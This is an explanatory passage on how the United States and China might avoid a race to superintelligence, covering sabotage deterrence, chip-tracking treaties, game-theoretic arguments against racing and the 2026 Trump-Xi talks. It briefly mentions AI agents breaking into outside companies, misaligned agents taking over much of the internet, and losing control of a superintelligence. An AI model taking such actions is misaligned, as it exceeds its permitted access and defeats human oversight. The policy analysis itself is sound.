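A second strategy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. They expect that any great power would act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could spy on the project, sabotage the training with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If each state knows that the others can do this, none should try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and want states to make the threat clearer so that it deters more reliably.

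Suppose, as an invented example, that a dash for dominance is worth 10 to a state if it succeeds and −5 if a rival sabotages it, and that holding back is worth 0. The dash is worse than holding back once the chance of sabotage exceeds two thirds. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing in time and a 90 percent chance of then sabotaging the dash, the overall chance of sabotage is 72 percent, so the threat deters the state. If the state thinks its rival would respond with sabotage only 70 percent of the time, the overall chance falls to 56 percent and the dash looks worthwhile.

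The plan's main weakness is that the threat depends on both sides agreeing about what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, an attempt to build superintelligence looks much like ordinary AI development until quite late. If AI is by then improving itself, the rival may have only weeks to decide whether to attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists his critique among several views of the plan.

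States that fear sabotage will also hide or bury their data centres, which makes every kind of agreement harder to verify. An attack on a data centre might also start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

### Negotiating limits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China ban runaway self-improvement and check on each other, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", but that getting the benefits of AI requires avoiding its risks.

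According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, the two governments would track 98.5 percent of chips by keeping them at audited sites. AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, developers would pause at models about as able as a human genius and use the time for alignment research, then deploy millions of them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that in the plan's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

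Neither country would have to trust the other, since both could inspect. But the plan estimates that the inspection technology will take one or two years to develop, and Amodei fears that misaligned agents could take over much of the internet sooner than that. Some chips would also remain untracked. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and 98.5 percent were tracked, a country that controlled all of the remaining 300,000 would have enough for three training runs of 100,000 chips each. The plan also assumes that chips will be trackable for only about ten years, so the deal has to achieve its aims before hidden computing becomes practical.

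*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter terms. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using present AI, but development would stop before it reached the level of genius. Stopping this early lowers the risk of a dangerous surprise, but it also gives both governments less reason to sign.

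The main objection to any such deal is that the two governments want to negotiate about different things. When they held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject the obvious bargain of chips in exchange for safety, as it did in 2024. By Amodei's reasoning, the bargain would undermine safety, because more chips for China would shorten the lead that leaves time for caution.

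MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose more limited cooperation. They recommend that officials and engineers share good technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, but leave out chips and open-source policy. Neither side would have to give anything up, so the exchange wouldn't slow anyone down.

### A race that defeats itself

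*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues against a race to superintelligence from the same assumptions that are usually used to justify one: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. If the advantage is that large, a state about to lose the race has good reason to attack first, and each side has good reason to rush a system that it may be unable to control. Winning could also be harmful, since whoever controlled such power at home could undermine liberal democracy.

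Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10, disaster −30, and nobody building superintelligence 0, and that the winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which would be a disaster. Racing would then be worth 4 on average to a country certain to win. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the rival starts an equally disastrous war to prevent that victory, the average falls to −2.8, which is worse than nobody building superintelligence. On the premises used to justify racing, the risk of war grows with the size of the prize. That risk may be greatest over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

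Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The argument is weak because it depends on leaders believing its premises. Trump compared warnings about AI to a hoax on the same day that he refused to slow AI development. A president who thinks the chance of disaster is close to zero will see himself in a prisoner's dilemma, even if he is mistaken. The argument is also stronger against a dash for superintelligence than against ordinary competition over better models, which offers no decisive advantage and gives nobody a reason to start a war. Ordinary competition can gradually become a dash for superintelligence, so a state might accept the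 whole argument and still not know when to stop.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | Written down | Only said | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | That AI should stay under human control (Xi) | Brakes on AI, and joint work with China (Trump) |
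| November | A Chinese summary of Xi's call for coordination on AI's security risks | That people should take part in major military decisions (Bessent) | Regulation that might hamper innovation (Trump) |

In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

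Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, it is uncertain whether Washington would have to inform Beijing if American AI agents broke into outside companies again, as OpenAI's did in July.

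Trump explicitly refused to work with China on AI as soon as the September summit ended, saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Bessent's prediction is hard to test because the United States has not proposed a joint slowdown. China might well reject one, or accept it and cheat.

The November talks produced a more specific promise, but it is less well documented. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. By comparison, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should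 control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written summary.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails but does not specify them. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

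Bessent said the military promise had "nothing to do with competition", and American chip policy supports his claim. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The best chip China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they try to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, the United States may have more time to be cautious than the benchmarks suggest. Trump and Xi still have to settle tariffs and an expiring trade truce, and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
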